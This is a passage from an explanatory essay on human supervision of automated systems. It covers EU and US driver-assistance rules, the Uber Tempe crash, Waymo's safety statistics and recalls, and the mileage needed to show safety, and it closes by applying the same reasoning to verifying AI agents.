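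Tesla's supervised system couldn't be approved under this regulation alone. The Dutch authority approved it in April 2026 by also using an EU exemption for new technology that doesn't comply with existing rules, according to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*. Approval across the EU needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported a delay. The committee next meets on 15 December, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote there as possible. Popa reports that the Dutch authority has kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't judge the case for approval.

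### What the NTSB asked for in 2026

American rules require much less, and the NTSB has asked for changes after the two BlueCruise crashes. In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations:

| To | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems that cover driver engagement, misuse and top speeds suited to what each system can do |
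| NHTSA | Require cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes |
| NHTSA | Require cars to record whether the automation was on, what alerts it gave and any faults |
| NHTSA | Require monitoring that adds up short glances, detects a phone held in the line of sight and gives timely alerts |
| Ford | Improve its monitoring in the same three ways |
| Ford | Allow BlueCruise only with emergency braking on, and limit how far it can exceed the speed limit |

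It also repeated an earlier call for all new cars to detect drunk drivers, a feature that might have prevented the Philadelphia crash whatever the automation did.

The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, a deadline that passed in July, but it can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations. The new recommendations replace five older ones, and the NTSB recorded the official response to three of those as unacceptable. The monitoring recommendation fits the evidence best because it targets the two flaws the investigators demonstrated. It would not help a driver who sees the obstacle and expects the car to brake.

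### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human supervision of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what their makers must do. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes enabling those people to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
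- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state.

When a high-risk system identifies someone from biometric data, two competent people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

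Neither article applies yet, because the EU postponed both in July 2026 when the technical standards were late. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

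The AI Act's clause on automation bias may achieve little. Volvo's researchers had told drivers about the car's limitations, and the Pakistani doctors had trained in judging AI output, but the systems' mistakes still misled some of the drivers and probably some of the doctors. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the bias also comes from design and from the setting where people work, and that the Act's focus on makers doesn't adequately address these causes. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. Inspectors can check whether a manual mentions automation bias more easily than whether users remember the warning while they work.

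### Who takes the blame?

A more basic objection is that requiring a human supervisor may protect the manufacturer instead of the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a supervisor a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the supervisor absorbs the blame, even for events they had little control over, and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Air France 447 is one of her examples.

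In 2022, Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Such policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its errors. Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the use is justified and that the proposed oversight works. He would also subject the agency's case to democratic review.

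A supervisor's responsibility depends on what he could have done. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes a view that people are responsible for a system only if they can understand it and intervene effectively. The Lion Air pilots could not understand software that nobody had told them about. The San Antonio driver could have watched the road without knowing how his cruise control treated stationary cars, but the car made it easy not to, so both he and Ford are to blame.

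The law can divide responsibility in the same way. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and the driver two-thirds responsible. The driver was using Autopilot and had bent down to look for his phone. Regulation 171 leaves responsibility with the driver but also requires the manufacturer to guard against foreseeable misuse.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further for cars that don't need watching. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible instead, and regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. If the car asks the person to take over, it must allow enough time and cope safely if nobody responds. The person becomes responsible again when they take over or when that time runs out. Parliament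 passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government was aiming to have it fully in place in the second half of 2027.

The Act gives no such immunity to someone supervising a Level 2 car, though it restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking the car drives itself. Full immunity would be a mistake at Level 2 because the driver still has to watch the road and would have less reason to. But making only the driver liable gives the manufacturer little reason to fix a timer that a 0.2-second glance can restart. Manufacturers can change the design of every car they sell, and employers can decide how much each reviewer has to check, so both should bear some of the cost when supervision predictably fails.

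Planted errors could make Green's proposal practical for AI systems. Before an organisation could count a human reviewer as a safeguard, it would have to plant realistic errors in ordinary work, at the volume and pace it intends to use, and publish the share its reviewers caught. If the reviewers caught one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, a regulator would have good reason to demand a different safeguard.

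## Can the transition period be skipped, and when is a system ready to run alone?

Google decided to skip the transition period after its employees had tried it. In autumn 2012, it let them use modified Lexuses that drove themselves on motorways. Each employee drove by hand to the motorway and then had to be ready to take back control at any moment, according to the journalist Matthew Strauss. Crider (2020) reports that the employees had agreed to stay alert, and that Google filmed them and would take the car away from anyone who did not.

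Chris Urmson, who directed the project, recalled one tester, a Porsche owner who had called self-driving cars "stupid" and joined only because he liked gadgets. Afterwards the man did not want to give the car back and said he had learned that he was a terrible driver, according to Fortune (2016).

But the cameras also showed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). John Krafcik, who later ran the project, said Google changed course a couple of days after the napping incident. He told reporters it was hard for these drivers to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness" (CleanTechnica, 2017). In a speech quoted in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, he said that the better such a system gets,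 "the more likely humans would be to trust it too much". From 2013 the project, which became Waymo, worked only on cars that need no driver.

None of these accounts gives the share of employees who misused the car. Krafcik joined two years after Google changed course, and Jalopnik treats the story as part of Waymo's corporate narrative. Still, Google gave up a product it had been developing, so it probably found the videos alarming.

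### Two ways to reach a driverless car

Waymo's strategy is to keep the public out of the driver's seat until the car no longer needs a driver. Passengers have no duty to supervise the car, so it doesn't matter if they stop paying attention. Tesla and most other carmakers instead sell a supervised system and improve it while customers use it.

Gradual release has advantages. Customers take the system onto far more roads than test drivers could, and they pay for it while the company is still developing it. It might also help drivers years earlier. Waymo first offered motorway rides in 2025, 12 years after it gave up on supervised motorway driving, and a supervised system might have prevented crashes in the meantime.

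Waymo itself cites a similar argument. A study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument applies to supervised cars only if the car and driver together are safer than the driver alone, and the studies of older Nissans and BMWs found no clear evidence that they are.

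### The crash in Tempe

A company that skips the transition period doesn't need the public to supervise its cars, but its employees still have to do so during testing. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The only person inside was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

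This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | What Uber's system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
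| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would travel along the next lane | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle directly in its path, and began a one-second pause | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
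| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not infer that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a marked crosswalk. Yet operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

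Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but she got no signal that the pause had begun. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit, Uber's design called for an alert and a gentle slowdown, not hard braking to make the impact less severe.

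Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking would have avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

Uber was therefore relying on the operator in the most urgent situations, but her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed she had not. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to react in time to avoid hitting her.

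The operator was much better prepared than a typical car owner. She had completed three weeks of training, including practice with dummies that stepped into the road. She had also supervised the car on that route 73 times. Uber banned phones and told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel. A camera filmed her, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Even so, in the 11 months to February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them.

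About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes it named were Uber's poor oversight, Uber's failure to guard against automation complacency, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also limited the cars to 25 mph and installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. An employer can impose such conditions on its staff far more easily than a carmaker can on its customers. So moving supervision from the public to employees can make it safer, but the employer then has to check that the employees are paying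 attention.

### Remote staff

Driverless taxis also depend on people outside the car. When a Waymo taxi encounters something unusual, it can contact a remote worker for more information about its surroundings. Waymo says this has helped it expand safely, and that an independent audit confirmed its cars still count as autonomous.

The remote worker answers a question and does not have to grab a steering wheel within two seconds. But the car still has to detect that it needs help, as in an announced handover, so a worker who waits for requests can't catch a silent failure.

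### Why Mercedes-Benz and BMW dropped Level 3

Level 3 was supposed to be a step between supervised and driverless cars, because the driver may look away until the car asks for help. In 2026 the two German companies that had offered it went back to Level 2, as described in electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*:

| | Level 3 system | Level 2 replacement |
|---|---|---|
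| BMW 7 Series | From 2024, on motorways at up to 60 km/h, for €6,000 | Hands off the wheel but eyes on the road, at up to 130 km/h, for an expected €1,450 |
| Mercedes-Benz S-Class | From 2021, on motorways at up to 95 km/h | Supervised driving from door to door |

The reasons given were cost, narrow use and weak demand. BMW's system needed expensive lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, and worked only in traffic jams or slow traffic. Buyers now pay less for a system they can use much more often, though they have to watch the road.

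Some analysts think the handover was the real obstacle. Recognising a limit early enough is harder at higher speeds, and neither company's system reached the 130 km/h that international rules allow. This fits the analysts' explanation, but the cost of sensors with enough range could explain it too.

Both companies also chose replacements that may require the driver to take over without warning, so they may have wanted to avoid responsibility for handovers rather than the handovers themselves. At Level 2, the driver is usually held responsible. General Motors still plans to let drivers look away on motorways from 2028, starting with an electric Cadillac, so the industry has not given up on Level 3.

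### How many miles would be enough?

In the formula *R* = *f* × *m*, removing the supervisor makes *m* equal to 1, because nobody is left to correct a failure. The system is ready to run alone only if *f* is low enough by itself.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show this for deaths. They used the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. To be 95% confident that its true rate is no worse than the American one, *n* must be so large that a fleet with exactly that rate would get this far without a death only 5% of the time:

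```
F                               =  1.09 / 100,000,000 deaths per mile
chance of no death in one mile  =  1 − F
chance of no death in n miles   =  (1 − F)^n

set this to 5%:      (1 − F)^n  =  0.05
solve for n:                 n  =  ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)
                                =  about 275 million miles
```

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

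Even a very safe fleet could fail this test. If its true death rate were a fifth of the American average, it would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Proving that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer. If its death rate were 20% lower than theirs, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. That would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent test for injuries takes only 161 million miles. A company can therefore have good evidence about injuries long before it has good evidence about deaths.

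Companies that release supervised systems collect miles much faster. If each of Tesla's 1.7 million subscribers used its system for 10 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 days. But those miles measure *R* instead of *f*, because the drivers may have prevented deaths. Engineers can study each intervention and estimate what the car would have done without it, but the result then depends on how accurate their estimates are.

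Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They recommend adding simulations and other tests, then pilot studies on public roads, with rules that regulators revise as they learn more.

### What a software change does to old evidence

The calculation assumes that the same system drove every mile, in conditions like those it will meet in future. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles without a death, gets a major software update and then drives another 10 million miles without a death. What the company can claim about the new version depends on how much the old miles count:

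| Weight given to the old miles | Highest death rate that 95% confidence allows, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.97 |
| Half | 1.9 |
| None | 30 |

The new version passes the test if the old version's miles count in full, but if they don't count at all, it could be 27 times as deadly as the average American driver. Arithmetic can't determine how much the old miles should count. An update that corrects one fault and changes nothing else shouldn't invalidate the old record, but a major update might introduce faults that the old miles couldn't have revealed.

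A safety researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out that if anything changes, some of the old evidence may no longer be relevant. But the researcher also considers Kalra and Paddock's approach unrealistic because it considers only a car's mileage. No company would develop a car without many other precautions, so the miles should add to the confidence that those precautions have already justified. A company that reasons this way may need fewer miles, but it then has to show that its earlier evidence was good.

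### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts here are approximate, worked out from its published differences and percentages:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
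|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% fewer |

These differences are too large for chance to plausibly explain. Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis, and its methods have passed peer review. However, the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo also cites, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models. This partly addresses the concern about old cars.

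Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare death rates, and it doesn't report deaths separately. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that its cars drive only on city roads it has mapped in advance. Waymo's figures also combine every version of its software and hardware, though recent versions account for most of the miles.

Total crashes can rise even while the cars get safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but that the crash rate per mile was falling, according to the newspaper's analysis of federal data.

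Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways, where it has driven too little for a comparison. In May 2026 it paused motorway rides after its cars drove into roadworks, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said he thought he was going to die when his taxi sped up as it passed construction signs and lights, with police in the distance.

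Waymo later resumed the rides. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of motorway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its motorways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended motorway rides in every city that had them, but kept testing on motorways with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

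On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*:

- **Closed motorway lanes.** Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. It reported no collisions or injuries, and was still working on a permanent remedy.
- **Police directing traffic.** In May, a car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but did not stay stopped after something blocked its view of him, and there was a collision. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

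The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so they would not have appeared in Waymo's crash figures even if those had included motorways. A system can therefore have a low crash rate and still have a failure that has not yet hurt anyone. These incidents were also a kind of silent failure. The Tesla that drove into closed lanes in Fairfield had a driver who was supposed to take over, but Slade could only wait for his taxi to leave the motorway.

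Waymo's earlier fixes did not fully work, either. It made changes after the May incidents, but more incidents followed in November. Federal regulators are also investigating cars that passed stopped school buses, and most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo has strong evidence that its cars can run without a supervisor on the city streets it has mapped, but does not yet have such evidence for motorways.

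### AI agents and new models

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, with tasks in place of miles. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a disastrous mistake in no more than one task in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 tasks without such a mistake. At 500 tasks a day, that takes 60 days. The company may replace the underlying model before then, and the agent may then fail in different ways even if its name and tools stay the same.

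Companies can rerun old tasks on a new model before they release it, which is much quicker than driving millions of miles again. But the old tasks have to resemble the new work, and someone has to find the silent failures among the results. Until the new model has its own record, a company could limit it to work that people can undo and have people check a random sample of its output, even if the previous model had qualified to run alone.
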